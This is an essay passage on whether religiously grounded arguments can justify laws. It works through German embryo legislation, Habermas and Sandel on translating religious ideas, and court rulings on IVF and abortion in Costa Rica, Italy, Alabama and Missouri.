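Whether a premise is theological depends on what supports it. "God gives every embryo a soul at conception" is theological, because it has no support without God. "Every human organism has equal worth" may be false, but people can defend or attack it without mentioning God. The journalist Nat Hentoff, an atheist, opposed abortion on such grounds. Belief in God doesn't settle the embryo's status, since the Christian and Jewish thinkers in the Pew Research Center's *Interfaith Panel looks to President’s Bioethics Council to frame public debate* disagreed about it. A premise held mostly by believers may still not be theological, so even when nearly all of a bill's supporters go to church, a legislator has to read their arguments to know whether they are theological.

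## German embryo law and Habermas on translating religious ideas

Opponents of embryo research won a limit on federal funding in the United States and a criminal law in Germany. Under the Bundestag's *Embryo Protection Act* (1990), anyone who uses a human embryo for a purpose other than preserving it faces up to three years in prison.

The act protects an embryo from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. Doctors may fertilise an egg only to make the woman it came from pregnant. In one treatment cycle they may fertilise only as many eggs as they can transfer to her, at most three, so German clinics should have few of the spare embryos that Americans were arguing about. The act also bans egg donation and surrogacy, but it punishes the doctors, not the surrogate or the couple.

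A person who clones a human embryo, crosses human and animal eggs and sperm, or alters genes that a child would pass on can get up to five years in prison. The act punishes destroying an embryo less severely, which is odd if an embryo is a person, since destroying one should then be the most serious offence in the act. (German law normally punishes the intentional killing of a born person with at least five years.) A scientist may alter the genes of a sperm cell in a dish, provided nobody will use it for fertilisation. The penalties suggest that legislators worried at least as much about how people come into being as about whether embryos survive.

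The 1990 act stopped Germans from taking stem cells out of embryos, but they could still import cells taken abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied for funding to do that, and a long public dispute followed. The Bundestag settled it with the *Stem Cell Act* (2002), which bans importing and using embryonic stem cells but allows exceptions. To qualify for an exception, the cells must come from lines that existed before 1 January 2002, and from embryos that fertility patients no longer needed and donated without payment. The research must also have "eminent" aims that scientists can't reach with other cells. Anyone who imports cells without approval risks three years in prison.

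The date was meant to keep German demand from causing anyone to destroy more embryos, and President Bush's 2001 cutoff had a similar aim. But according to DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*, the Bundestag voted in 2008 to move the date to 1 May 2007, so laboratories abroad could reasonably guess that it might move again. In 2011, parliament also relaxed the older act by adding a section that lets doctors test embryos for serious hereditary diseases in limited cases.

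### Three kinds of argument

Neither act mentions God. The Stem Cell Act cites the state's duties to protect human dignity and the right to life and to guarantee freedom of research. These duties come from the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, which opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. Its drafters were writing after the Nazi regime had murdered disabled people as "life unworthy of life".

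That history still shapes German arguments about embryos. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) quotes a May 2001 speech in which the federal president, Johannes Rau, warned against starting "to distinguish between life worth living and life not worth living". Rau thought that people who began to do so would find no stopping point. This prediction is supported by a terrible example, and citizens of any religion can assess it.

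The Catholic and Protestant churches argued from Genesis 1:27, in which God creates man in his own image. In public they made the argument in constitutional terms, claiming that an egg fertilised in a laboratory already has human rights. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called this an "unfortunate" attempt at translation. He wanted to protect embryos too, but he thought that a state neutral between worldviews could not declare them full bearers of rights. He also did not accept the opposite claim, that personhood obviously begins at birth, because he thought it rested just as much on contested philosophy.

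Habermas argues instead that something may be "not for us to dispose over" without being a person. His example is a funeral law in the state of Bremen. Officials had classed dead fetuses as "ethical garbage", and the state parliament decided that cemeteries should bury them in collective graves. The legislators thought a fetus deserved respect, but not the individual funeral that a dead child would have. Habermas thinks living embryos likewise deserve less protection than a human right gives, but more than an ordinary interest receives.

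### Made in God's image, or made by an equal

Habermas offered his own translation of Genesis in "Faith and Knowledge", a speech he gave in October 2001 on receiving the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. He said that people who are "tone-deaf" to religion could still understand what the verse means. His reading goes roughly like this:

1. God is love, and makes human beings in his image. Love needs somebody who is free to return it, so the creature must be free.
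2. The creature is still not God's equal, because God made her and she did not make God.
3. This difference lets God give her a form without controlling her. An engineer settles how a product will behave, whereas God enables her to be free and obliges her to be.
4. Now suppose another human being takes God's place and chooses her genes to suit himself, with no reason to think she would consent. The difference between maker and creature has gone, and one equal has fixed part of another's nature.

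He ended with a question. Would the first person to do this not destroy the equal freedom that exists among people "of equal birth"?

The secular version, which takes up most of his book, starts from step 4. At present, a person's genes come from chance, so nobody else can claim to have written them. Parents shape their children in other ways, but a child can argue with her parents about piano lessons, and as an adult she can reject what they wanted for her. She can't argue with her genetic program, which Habermas calls a "mute" fact that she can interpret but never revise. The relationship is also one-sided, because the designed person can never design her designer. He fears that she would stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who planned her.

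Habermas makes an exception for treatment. A doctor who repairs a gene that would cause a terrible disease can presume that the future patient would agree, since practically everyone would. Parents who pick a talent for mathematics can't presume this, because the child may want to be an athlete.

Habermas's argument met strong objections when he presented it at a colloquium run by Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel. Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked why a person's moral standing should depend on whether her genes came from chance or from somebody's decision. They argued that people grant one another equal standing by how they treat one another, and that they could treat a designed person as an equal. Dieter Birnbacher pointed out that nobody regards test-tube babies as lesser citizens.

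Habermas replied that he meant a harm the designed person does to herself when she finds that she can't take sole responsibility for a life somebody else partly planned. He was not predicting discrimination. But this is still a psychological forecast, and he admits earlier in the book that people might get used to the knowledge and say "so what?". If they did, he could object only to the one-way relationship between designer and designed. Parents already make choices for their children that nobody can undo, such as which language they first speak, and few people feel inferior to their parents for that. Habermas considers the harder case of a child whose parents drill her in tennis before she is old enough to refuse. If the training is as irrevocable as a gene, the comparison may be as much a reason to object to the training as to accept the genetic design.

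### An ethics of the species

Habermas separates moral questions, which concern what is equally good for everybody, from ethical questions, which concern who we are and how we want to live. He thinks moral questions have answers all citizens can accept, but a neutral state should not normally impose answers to ethical ones. His argument about design doesn't fit neatly into either category. A designer violates nobody's rights at the time, because the person being designed doesn't yet exist. But according to Habermas, the designer damages people's picture of themselves as free authors of their lives and as equals by birth, and without that picture they might lose interest in being moral at all.

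Habermas calls this picture the ethical self-understanding of the species. He thinks that it differs from a nation's customs or a church's creed because the great religions and the humanist traditions all support some version of it. (He also mentions predictions that intelligent robots will replace human beings, as an extreme example of ideas that unsettle it.)

In the same book, Habermas says that only strictly moral arguments ultimately count in a democracy's disputes, but he breaks this rule by defending limits on genetic engineering with an ethical argument. Rawls might well have classed that argument as part of a comprehensive doctrine. Habermas acknowledges that it is not a conclusive moral argument and presents it instead as a reason to proceed "with caution and moderation".

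### What the translation loses

The churches wanted to protect embryos in laboratories, but Habermas's argument hardly covers them because it depends on a future person who will learn that somebody designed her. If scientists destroy the embryo after five days, there will be no such person. Habermas sees the problem and falls back on a slippery-slope argument that research on embryos would dull people's feelings about human life and so clear the way for designing children. That may be true, but Britain has licensed embryo research since 1990 and still forbids doctors to implant genetically altered embryos.

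The secular version also leaves out God as someone who can be wronged. In the religious version, a person who designs a child wrongs the child's creator even if the child is later delighted with her genes, whereas without God her delight removes much of the complaint.

In the speech, Habermas describes a further loss. When philosophers turned sin into guilt, and broken commandments into offences against human laws, "something was lost". Without the idea of sin, a wrongdoer can't hope that God will forgive him and restore the people he harmed, even the dead. Habermas recalls a 1937 exchange of letters in which Walter Benjamin hoped that remembrance could somehow repair past injustice, and Max Horkheimer answered that "the slaughtered are really slaughtered". Habermas agrees with Horkheimer, but he thinks that unbelievers feel the lack of such hope.

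Habermas still regards translation as the best way for a secular society to learn from religion without destroying it. His model is Kant, who turned the authority of God's commands into the unconditional force of moral duty. Other writers doubt that a translated argument is still the same argument. The Immanent Frame's *Translation and transformation* uses the example of Thomas Aquinas's proofs of God's existence, which tried to turn faith into knowledge. Restating them for unbelievers might be informative, but it would not reproduce what Aquinas was doing. Vander Schel's *Jürgen Habermas on the (Non-)Translatability of Religious Meaning* finds that Habermas himself moved toward this view, accepting that some religious meaning can't be reduced to secular terms.

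A legislator can accept some of these losses, because she is trying to find out whether Genesis supports a law, not to preserve everything it means to a believer. The missing protection for research embryos matters much more to her than the missing hope of resurrection.

### Who has to translate, and where

In his 2005 lecture *Religion in the Public Sphere*, Habermas asks who should translate religious reasons into secular ones. He accepts Wolterstorff's complaint that many devout people can't set their faith aside when they think about justice, and adds that some lack the knowledge or imagination to find secular reasons for what they believe. He argues that a state that protects their way of life should not ask them to separate their faith from their politics before they may speak.

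Habermas therefore distinguishes the informal public sphere, where citizens argue with one another, from the institutions of the state. In the informal sphere, believers may argue in purely religious terms without offering a secular equivalent. His institutional translation proviso requires parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations to use only reasons in a language equally accessible to all citizens. To enforce it, he thinks the president of a parliament should have the power to strike religious justifications from the minutes.

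Religious arguments can therefore affect the law only if somebody translates them first, and Habermas gives secular citizens part of that work. They have to take seriously the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth, and help find words for it that others can use. He thinks people who regard religion as a relic, and religious freedom as protection for "an endangered species", can't do this. He also says the state can't make them change their minds.

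Rawls's proviso would let a legislator quote Genesis in a floor debate about superintelligence as long as political reasons followed, whereas Habermas would have the religious justification deleted from the record. But a citizen who votes for a ban only because she believes God wants it can fall short of Rawls's duty of civility, while Habermas asks her only to accept that her reason won't count inside parliament. Rawls also never required atheists to look for political reasons in other people's scriptures.

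Finlayson's *Rawls and Habermas on Religion and Public Reason* reports that nearly all commentators see no essential difference between the two views. It adds that Habermas was answering objections about unfairness to believers that don't apply to Rawls, properly understood. The commentators have a point about the laws that would result, since on either view a law needs reasons that don't depend on anyone's religion. But Habermas is easier on voters than Rawls and harder on legislators, and his rule about the minutes seems needlessly harsh. If a member has given a good secular argument, it is hard to see whom she harms by adding that she also believes its conclusion on God's authority.

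Germany is less strict about keeping theology out of its institutions. The Stem Cell Act sets up a commission of nine experts to review research proposals and reserves four of the places for ethics and theology. But the commission may consider only whether the research has eminent aims and whether other cells would do. The act also forbids officials to refuse a project merely because the cells came from embryos. So a theologian on the commission can't vote against a project on the ground that all such research is murder.

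### Lafont and Cooke

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that Habermas has only moved the unfair burden onto secular citizens. In the informal sphere, believers may say what they think, while an unbeliever who considers a religious argument worthless is supposed to keep that to himself and search the argument for hidden truth. Lafont would let everybody give the reasons they actually hold, provided they answer any objection based on values that all democratic citizens share.

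Lafont's condition also addresses a weakness in how Habermas's scheme treats believers. The Immanent Frame's *Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* explains that believers may offer exclusively religious reasons "in the hope that" others will translate them. If nobody does, the believers may go on campaigning and voting as before. Under Lafont's condition, someone who wants the engineer jailed for offending God would have to give her a reason other than "God forbids it" why this doesn't violate her equal freedom.

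The philosopher Maeve Cooke thinks Habermas draws his line in the wrong place. She sees the danger to democracy in authoritarian argument, in which a speaker claims a truth that nobody else may question. Since a believer can argue from scripture and welcome criticism, while an atheist can be dogmatic, Cooke would admit some religious arguments into parliament and be suspicious of some secular ones. This is good advice about how to argue, but it does little to justify the law to the engineer. Even a biblical argument offered modestly and open to revision gives her no reason to accept a prison sentence unless she accepts the Bible.

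### A gift without a giver

Michael Sandel's case against designing children is a second attempt to translate a religious idea into secular argument. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) he objects to the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our own purposes. He thinks people who want this forget that talents and children are gifts. Parents can't choose what sort of child they get, so they learn what the theologian William May called "an openness to the unbidden". Sandel allows medicine because doctors can stop once a patient is healthy, whereas parents competing for taller or cleverer children would never have a point at which to stop.

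In PBS's *Michael Sandel* (2007), an interviewer asked Sandel whether this was a religious argument, and he answered "Yes and no". Many traditions hold that good things come from God, but he thinks people can appreciate a child as a gift "without necessarily presupposing that there is a giver". He said all that matters is that the child is not wholly the parents' product.

Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, argues that this doesn't work. If God exists, nothing is completely unbidden, because some agent is ultimately responsible for everything that happens. The Moravian Church, an evangelical Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether some couples should marry. Its members could trust the result because they thought it expressed God's will. If God doesn't exist, the result is only chance, and a parent who cares how a child turns out has no obvious reason to prefer chance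 to a careful choice. Kahane suspects that Sandel is really worried about people leaving their assigned place in a cosmic order, which atheists don't believe in.

Kahane adds that people who ban a technology to preserve chance are themselves exercising mastery. This objection is clever but not very damaging, because someone who leaves her phone at home to enjoy a walk is also exercising control, and she can still enjoy the walk.

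His main and stronger objection is that gratitude for a gift and humility before its giver make most sense if there is a giver. But Sandel has other arguments that don't need one. He says that people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share with those who were less lucky, and that they might feel less reason to share if they or their parents had chosen those talents. He also thinks that parents who pick a child's traits will love the child less unconditionally. An atheist can take both claims seriously, but they are predictions about how people would behave, so evidence could refute them.

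They also do not lead easily to a criminal law. Sandel told PBS that his emphasis was "not on banning or regulating", and he supports embryonic stem cell research. Courts are poorly equipped to punish a parent's lack of humility, even if it may be a fault.

### Four checks on a translation

Habermas and Sandel each start with a religious idea and end with a secular argument that differs from it in ways a reader could easily miss. Anyone who claims to have translated a religious case for a law into secular terms, including a Catholic case against superintelligence, should check four things.

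1. The secular argument keeps the conclusion. It supports the same law, covering the same acts.
2. It keeps the strength. If the original was absolute or permanent, the translation has to be as well.
3. It needs no hidden theology. Each step still has some support if God does not exist.
4. It could persuade an unbeliever. Someone who weighed it fairly could change her mind about the law without changing her mind about God.

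The churches' claim that embryos have human rights does well on the first two checks, since it would forbid destroying any embryo for any purpose. It can also pass the other two, but only if it rests on an argument like Finnis's and not on Genesis alone.

An argument can pass one of the third and fourth checks and fail the other. Leon Kass's appeal to repugnance at cloning contains no theology, but it gives people who don't feel the repugnance no reason to oppose cloning. Habermas's argument does give unbelievers a reason for a ban. An unbeliever can understand why she might resent another person's plan for her life, and could come to favour a ban on such plans for that reason. Nagel's doubts don't settle whether the argument passes, because the check requires only that a fair-minded unbeliever *could* be convinced.

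It is hard to pass all four at once, because a translator who wants to persuade unbelievers will look for weaker premises, and weaker premises usually support a narrower law. *Splicing Life* turned the warning against playing God into advice to think about consequences. Almost nobody rejects that advice, but it forbids very little.

A legislator may still use an argument that fails the first two checks, but only for the law it supports. Habermas gives her a reason to stop parents from choosing a child's talents, but much less reason to imprison a scientist for studying a five-day-old embryo that nobody will ever implant, which German law also does.

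## How courts judge laws with religious grounds

A scientist convicted under the German act could ask a court to strike it down. The judges would decide whether a constitution or a treaty allows the law, not whether the legislators had met the duty of civility, which no court enforces. A court can therefore uphold a law that violates public reason or strike down one that satisfies it. In 2000 Costa Rica's constitutional judges banned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) using arguments from biology and human rights, and an international court later overruled them. In 2019 Missouri's legislature banned most abortions in a statute that refers to Almighty God, and a state judge upheld it.

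### How Costa Rica banned IVF

According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), Costa Rica's ban on IVF grew out of an attempt to permit it. In February 1995 the health ministry issued a decree that allowed IVF for married couples. Doctors could fertilise at most six eggs in a cycle and had to transfer every embryo to the woman, without freezing or discarding any. One private clinic offered the treatment, and its patients had 15 babies.

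In April 1995 a citizen named Hermes Navarro del Valle asked the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court to annul the decree. He argued that human life begins at fertilisation, and he compared putting six embryos into a woman to "Russian roulette". In March 2000 the judges agreed with him. They held that only the legislature may restrict fundamental rights, so the ministry had no power to issue the decree. That alone would have sent the matter to the legislature, but the judges went on to hold that the legislature couldn't permit IVF either. They reasoned roughly as follows:

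1. Specialists disagree about when a human life begins. Some think an early embryo has only the potential for life, while others think it is already a unique human being, because it has all the genetic information it needs.
2. The second group is right, so an embryo is a person from conception.
3. The constitution and the American Convention on Human Rights protect every person's right to life.
4. IVF exposes embryos to a disproportionate risk of death. Many embryos die in nature too, but in IVF people deliberately create them, knowing that a large share will not survive.
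5. Therefore no law may authorise IVF.

Catholicism is Costa Rica's state religion, but an unbeliever can follow all five steps. The disputed step is the second, which resembles Finnis's argument from embryology. Two judges dissented, regarding infertility as a genuine disease and IVF as a way to exercise the freedom to found a family.

The ban was conditional. The judges said that science might improve the technique until their objections disappeared, and that nobody could authorise it "at least while its scientific development remains at the current state". In 2008, after a woman named Ileana Henchoz sued the social security system for treatment, a lower court held that the ban didn't cover a version of IVF in which doctors fertilise a single egg and transfer it. The concession was small, because many eggs fail and doctors normally fertilise several. But a conditional ban is supposed to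 work this way, with a court checking whether the original objection still applies.

### The Inter-American Court on conception

Nine couples took Costa Rica to the Inter-American Court, which enforces the American Convention. Some had been partway through IVF when the ban took effect. A few travelled abroad for treatment, and others couldn't afford to. One man testified that he and his partner had stopped going to mass because the priest described people who wanted IVF as child killers. By then Costa Rica was the only country that expressly prohibited IVF.

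The government relied on Article 4 of the Convention, which requires the law to protect the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights therefore had to decide what "conception" and "in general" meant.

The judges first said that there is no agreed definition of when life begins. Some people see a fertilised egg as a complete human life, and the judges thought some of these views might be associated with ideas that give embryos "metaphysical attributes". They said, in terms close to Rawls's, that such ideas could not justify preferring one body of scientific literature when interpreting the Convention, because that would mean "imposing specific types of beliefs on others who do not share them".

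The judges then decided that conception happens when the embryo implants in the uterus, about a week after fertilisation. One reason was an expert witness's testimony that in 1969, when states signed the Convention, the standard Spanish dictionary defined conceiving as becoming pregnant. The other was that an embryo that never implants has no chance of developing.

Neither reason is very good. The judges acknowledged that before IVF nobody had considered fertilisation outside a woman's body, so the drafters had little cause to distinguish between two events a few days apart. And an embryo's need for a uterus doesn't show what an embryo is, just as a newborn's need for food and warmth doesn't show what a newborn is. The judges warned against imposing one contested view of the embryo and then adopted another, much as Fleck did when he called his own theory of personhood a scientific fact.

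The judges had a better argument about the words "in general". The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had inserted them in the 1960s because several American states allowed abortion in some circumstances. At the 1969 conference, Brazil and the Dominican Republic tried to delete the whole phrase about conception, while Ecuador tried to delete only "in general". All three failed. The final wording leaves room for exceptions, so the Convention can't require absolute protection for embryos. The judges concluded that protection should be "gradual and incremental", increasing as the embryo develops.

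### Weighing the ban

Because a treaty that doesn't require a ban may still permit one, the Inter-American judges also asked whether the ban was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits could justify the harm.

The judges found the harm severe, because for some couples IVF was the only way to have a biological child. The ban also did more harm to women, to people who couldn't pay for treatment abroad, and to infertile people, whom the judges considered protected by disability rights. They thought the ban did very little to protect embryos, since embryos also die in natural pregnancies and Costa Rica allowed artificial insemination, which carries a risk of losing them too.

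Experts disagreed on that last point. One said that of every ten embryos conceived naturally, only two or three survive to birth. Another put the losses at around 30 percent in natural conception and 90 percent in IVF, though she admitted that the natural figure was hard to estimate. The judges didn't choose between them, saying it was enough that embryos are lost in both processes. But the difference between the loss rates matters a good deal to someone who thinks embryos are persons. If the second expert was right, the ban protected embryos more than the judges acknowledged. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on their earlier finding that the Convention doesn't protect an embryo before implantation.

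In its 2012 judgment the court told Costa Rica to lift the ban, regulate IVF, offer it through the social security system, and give the couples free psychological treatment for up to four years. Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi dissented. Costa Rica's legislators then argued for years without passing a law. In September 2015 the president authorised IVF by decree, but the Constitutional Chamber annulled the decree, again ruling that only the legislature could regulate the matter. In February 2016 the Inter-American Court ordered the decree to stay in force, and clinics resumed treatment.

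### Italy and the margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a different treaty for most of Europe, is more willing to let a country settle such questions for itself. It gives governments a "margin of appreciation", a range of choices it won't overrule even if its judges would have chosen differently. The margin is usually narrow when a law affects an especially important part of someone's life or identity. It is wider when European states disagree about the issue, particularly if it is a sensitive moral one.

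The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) concerned five frozen embryos that Adelina Parrillo and her partner had created at a Rome clinic in 2002. In November 2003 a bomb killed him in Iraq, where he was reporting on the war. Parrillo decided against implantation and asked the clinic to release the embryos for stem cell research. The clinic refused because a 2004 law had made experiments on embryos a crime, punishable by two to six years in prison and a fine of at least 50,000 euros. The law also prohibited destroying the embryos, so they remained frozen.

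The judges agreed that the fate of Parrillo's embryos was part of her private life, which the European Convention protects. Italy therefore had to show that its interference served one of the aims the Convention lists. Its lawyers didn't cite any of these aims, but said that the law protected the embryo's "potential for life". The judges linked this to two of the listed aims, protecting morals and protecting the rights and freedoms of others, without deciding whether embryos count as "others".

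The judges then gave Italy a wide margin of discretion. They thought donating embryos to science was not a core part of Parrillo's identity in the way that becoming a parent would be, and Europe had no consensus on the subject. Of the 40 countries the judges had information about, 17 allowed research on human embryonic cell lines. Andorra, Latvia, Croatia and Malta expressly prohibited any research on embryonic cells, and several others permitted it only under strict conditions. The court ruled for Italy by 16 votes to one.

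The dissenter, Judge András Sajó of the European Court of Human Rights, pointed out that only a few countries prohibit all research on embryonic stem cells. Parrillo also complained that Italian law was inconsistent because it allowed abortion and let laboratories use cell lines from embryos destroyed abroad. The majority answered that these inconsistencies didn't directly affect her claim. But in 2012, in *Costa and Pavan v. Italy*, the court had ruled against Italy partly because couples could not screen embryos for a serious disease, even though they could abort a fetus that had it. The applicants in that case were trying to have a healthy child.

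Religion came up in the Parrillo judgment mainly as evidence that Italy had debated the law properly. A parliamentary report described the liveliest arguments as a contest between supporters of a secular state and supporters of a "denominational" one. For a follower of Rawls, this would be a reason to look more closely at how the winning side justified the law. The European judges took it as a sign that the legislators had considered the competing interests. They also noted that referendums on the law had failed because too few people voted. (Italy's Catholic bishops had urged people to stay at home.)

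The aim of protecting "morals" would also be a problem for Rawls. The European Convention lets governments restrict private life to protect morals, and it doesn't require that all reasonable citizens could accept those morals. A government that relies on a contested view of human life can therefore satisfy the court without meeting the requirement of public reason.

The two international courts reached different results partly because Costa Rica had stopped people from having children, while Italy had stopped a woman from giving embryos away. But the courts also differ in how readily they defer to national governments. Costa Rica asked for a margin of appreciation, and the Inter-American judges said that, given their other findings, they had no need to rule on the request. The argument for the European approach is that judges from many countries are badly placed to decide when human life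 matters, and that a country that dislikes its own answer can change it by voting. The argument against it is that the person who needs a court has usually already lost the vote, and the margin is widest on the moral questions where a religious majority is most likely to have outvoted her.

### Laws that agree with a religion

American courts start from the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids Congress to make any law "respecting an establishment of religion". The Supreme Court has applied the clause to the states since 1947. The clause prohibits an official church, but judges have had to decide whether it also prohibits ordinary laws that come from religious belief.

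In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), employees of a department store challenged their convictions for selling goods, including floor wax and a toy, on a Sunday. The law's religious origin was obvious, since Maryland's code still listed its Sunday rules under "Sabbath Breaking". The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because it thought Sunday laws had come to serve the secular purpose of giving everyone a common day of rest. It held that choosing a day most Christians already observed did not make the law invalid. But the justices added that a Sunday law could still be unconstitutional if its text, history or effect showed that its purpose was to use the state's coercive power to aid religion.

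In *Harris v. McRae* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to abortion. The Hyde Amendment stopped Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, from paying for most abortions. The challengers argued that it wrote into law the Catholic Church's teaching on when life begins and the sinfulness of abortion. The justices replied, quoting *McGowan*, that a law may "coincide or harmonize with the tenets of some or all religions" without establishing a religion. They noted that the government may ban stealing even though Judaism and Christianity also oppose it. They added that the amendment reflected "traditionalist" values as much as the views of any particular church.

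The comparison with theft is a little too simple, because everyone has a secular reason to want laws against theft, whereas people dispute the secular case for protecting an embryo. But the court did not need everyone to accept that case. It had already recognised protecting potential life as a legitimate aim of government, and it asked only whether the amendment was rationally related to that aim. This is a much lower standard than Rawls's, which requires that the losing side could reasonably accept the law.

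The challengers also argued that the amendment interfered with women whose Protestant or Jewish beliefs supported abortion in some cases. The justices never decided this because none of the pregnant women in the case had claimed that her religion led her to seek an abortion, so none had standing to raise it. The engineer who doesn't believe in God would have the same difficulty, because a ban on superintelligence may offend her but doesn't stop her from practising a religion.

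### When a religious purpose sank a law

The Supreme Court sometimes struck down a law because its purpose was religious. From 1971, it used a three-part test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman*. A law had to have a secular purpose, its main effect could neither advance nor inhibit religion, and it could not entangle the government excessively with religion.

In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law because of its purpose. The law did not require public schools to teach either evolution or "creation science", but a school that taught one had to teach the other. The legislature said that it wanted to protect academic freedom. The Court said that it normally defers to a legislature's stated purpose, but that the statement must be "sincere and not a sham". The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Keith, had told a hearing that he would prefer schools to teach neither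 theory, which is hard to reconcile with protecting academic freedom. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, also observed that, out of all the subjects in science, the legislature had singled out the one theory that certain religious groups had historically opposed.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist. Education Week (1987) reported that he saw "no adequate basis for disbelieving the secular purpose" written into the act. He also worried more broadly that legislators vote for many reasons at once and judges can't reliably tell which one counts. A senator might support a bill because of his faith, his voters, a deal with a colleague, or all three.

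Scalia's worry is reasonable, and it applies even more strongly to the public. But the majority's approach, like Rawls's principle of legitimacy, requires the stated reason to be sincere. In Rawls's theory, an insincere legislator has wronged her fellow citizens but her law may still stand, whereas the Court in *Edwards* struck down the law after finding the stated reason insincere.

The court rarely used this power, and mostly in cases about public schools or official religious displays, where the government itself was teaching or promoting a religious message. It did not strike down an ordinary criminal ban on the ground that the legislators who passed it had religious motives.

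### What the praying coach changed

The purpose test became much weaker in 2022. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Joseph Kennedy, a high school football coach who lost his job for kneeling in prayer on the field after games. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the majority announced that it had abandoned the *Lemon* test as "abstract" and "ahistorical". Judges should now interpret the Establishment Clause by its original meaning and by history. According to Chen's *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District*, all nine justices now agree that *Lemon* no longer governs.

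The justices did not overrule *Edwards*, so lawyers can still argue that a law needs a secular purpose. The argument is decent, because *McGowan* treated religious purpose as relevant ten years before *Lemon*. But *Edwards* relied on the *Lemon* test, and a lower court that reads *Kennedy* broadly may decide that a legislature's purpose matters only if the founders would have objected to it.

History doesn't clearly favour either side. American states in the founding period had Sunday laws and punished blasphemy, so a judge who looks at what legislators did might find nothing strange in a criminal law that invokes God. But James Madison attacked state support for religion in Virginia, and a judge could look to the founders' arguments instead. The majority in *Kennedy* asked for both "historical practices and understandings", without saying what to do when the two conflict.

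The government still may not force anyone to take part in religion. The Federalist Society's *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District’s Effect on the Establishment Clause* notes that the majority kept this rule and found that the coach had coerced nobody. The rule doesn't help much in challenging a ban on conduct. The Supreme Court allowed Maryland to require shops to close on Sunday, which looks more like a religious observance than declining to build a computer system does.

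### Alabama's frozen embryos

In December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room, removed several frozen embryos and dropped them. Three couples sued the clinic under an 1872 statute that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a minor child. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that the statute covered the embryos. Justice Jay Mitchell's majority opinion relied on the statute's wording, which he found made no exception for children outside the womb, and on earlier cases that had applied it to children in the womb.

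Chief Justice Tom Parker agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that drew more attention than Mitchell's. In 2018 Alabama's voters had added to the state constitution a policy of supporting "the sanctity of unborn life". Parker drew on Genesis, Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin to interpret "sanctity". He concluded that God made every person in his image (the doctrine of *imago dei*), that each life therefore has a value beyond human calculation, and that anyone who wrongfully destroys one incurs God's wrath.

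Parker could say that he was doing his job. Rawls wanted judges to decide by legal materials and not by their own beliefs, and the voters had put the word "sanctity", which has a religious history, into the constitution. If they meant it religiously, explaining the theology was part of interpreting the law. But many unbelievers also use "sanctity of life" to mean that killing is gravely wrong. Parker chose the theological meaning, and he did not need to discuss God's wrath to decide a claim for damages.

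Parker's theology probably made no legal difference. A concurring opinion by one judge binds nobody, and the majority had reached the same result without it. If a clinic argued that the ruling established a religion, a court could cite *Harris* and reply that the majority's reading of the statute merely coincides with what some churches teach. A majority opinion that used Parker's theological reasoning would have been much easier to challenge, at least before *Kennedy*.

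After the ruling, several clinics stopped IVF treatment for fear of being sued. Within three weeks, the state enacted a law that protects IVF providers from liability when embryos are damaged or die. Many of the legislators who voted for it had also supported Alabama's near-total ban on abortion. They did not say whether a frozen embryo is a child. In October 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the defendant clinic's appeal, so the ruling stands, but the new law limits its effect.

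### Missouri names Almighty God

Missouri's legislature passed an abortion ban in 2019, and it took effect in June 2022, when the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. ABC News' *Missouri abortion ban wasn't about lawmakers imposing religious beliefs, judge says* reports that one section of the law begins "In recognition that Almighty God is the author of life". In January 2023, fourteen members of the clergy sued. *Rev. Blackmon v. Missouri*, from Americans United, a campaign group that helped to represent them, says they came from seven denominations and supported access to abortion because of their faith. They argued that the state had imposed "one narrow religious belief" on everybody, and the law's reference to God looked like ideal evidence for their claim.

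They relied on Missouri's constitution, which separates church and state in more detail than the First Amendment does. This was a sensible choice so soon after *Kennedy*, and it let them avoid the discouraging federal precedents. An earlier Missouri abortion law had declared in its preamble that human life begins at conception. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court let that declaration stand because a preamble does not by itself regulate anyone. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on this point because he thought the declaration endorsed a religious tenet and had no secular purpose.

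The same statement about conception later appeared in a booklet that Missouri required abortion providers to offer their patients. According to an opinion from Missouri Courts, a woman called Ms. Doe sued during her compulsory 72-hour wait and then had the abortion. Doe, a member of the Satanic Temple, argued that the state was promoting a religious belief she rejected. In 2019 the Missouri Supreme Court ruled against her, following *Harris*.

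On 14 June 2024 Judge Jason Sengheiser ruled against the clergy as well. He noted that the preamble to Missouri's constitution expresses "profound reverence" for the "Supreme Ruler of the Universe", so the abortion law's mention of God was not unusual. He also held that the belief that life begins at conception is not necessarily religious.

His second reason is the better one, since Finnis and others have defended that belief without mentioning God. The comparison with the preamble is weaker, because a constitution that expresses reverence for God doesn't use God as a reason to imprison anyone, whereas the abortion law cited God's authorship of life to help justify its penalties. Still, a court that struck out the sentence would have left the ban unchanged. The clergy needed to show that the ban had no other justification, but the legislators had also justified it with claims about fetal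 development.

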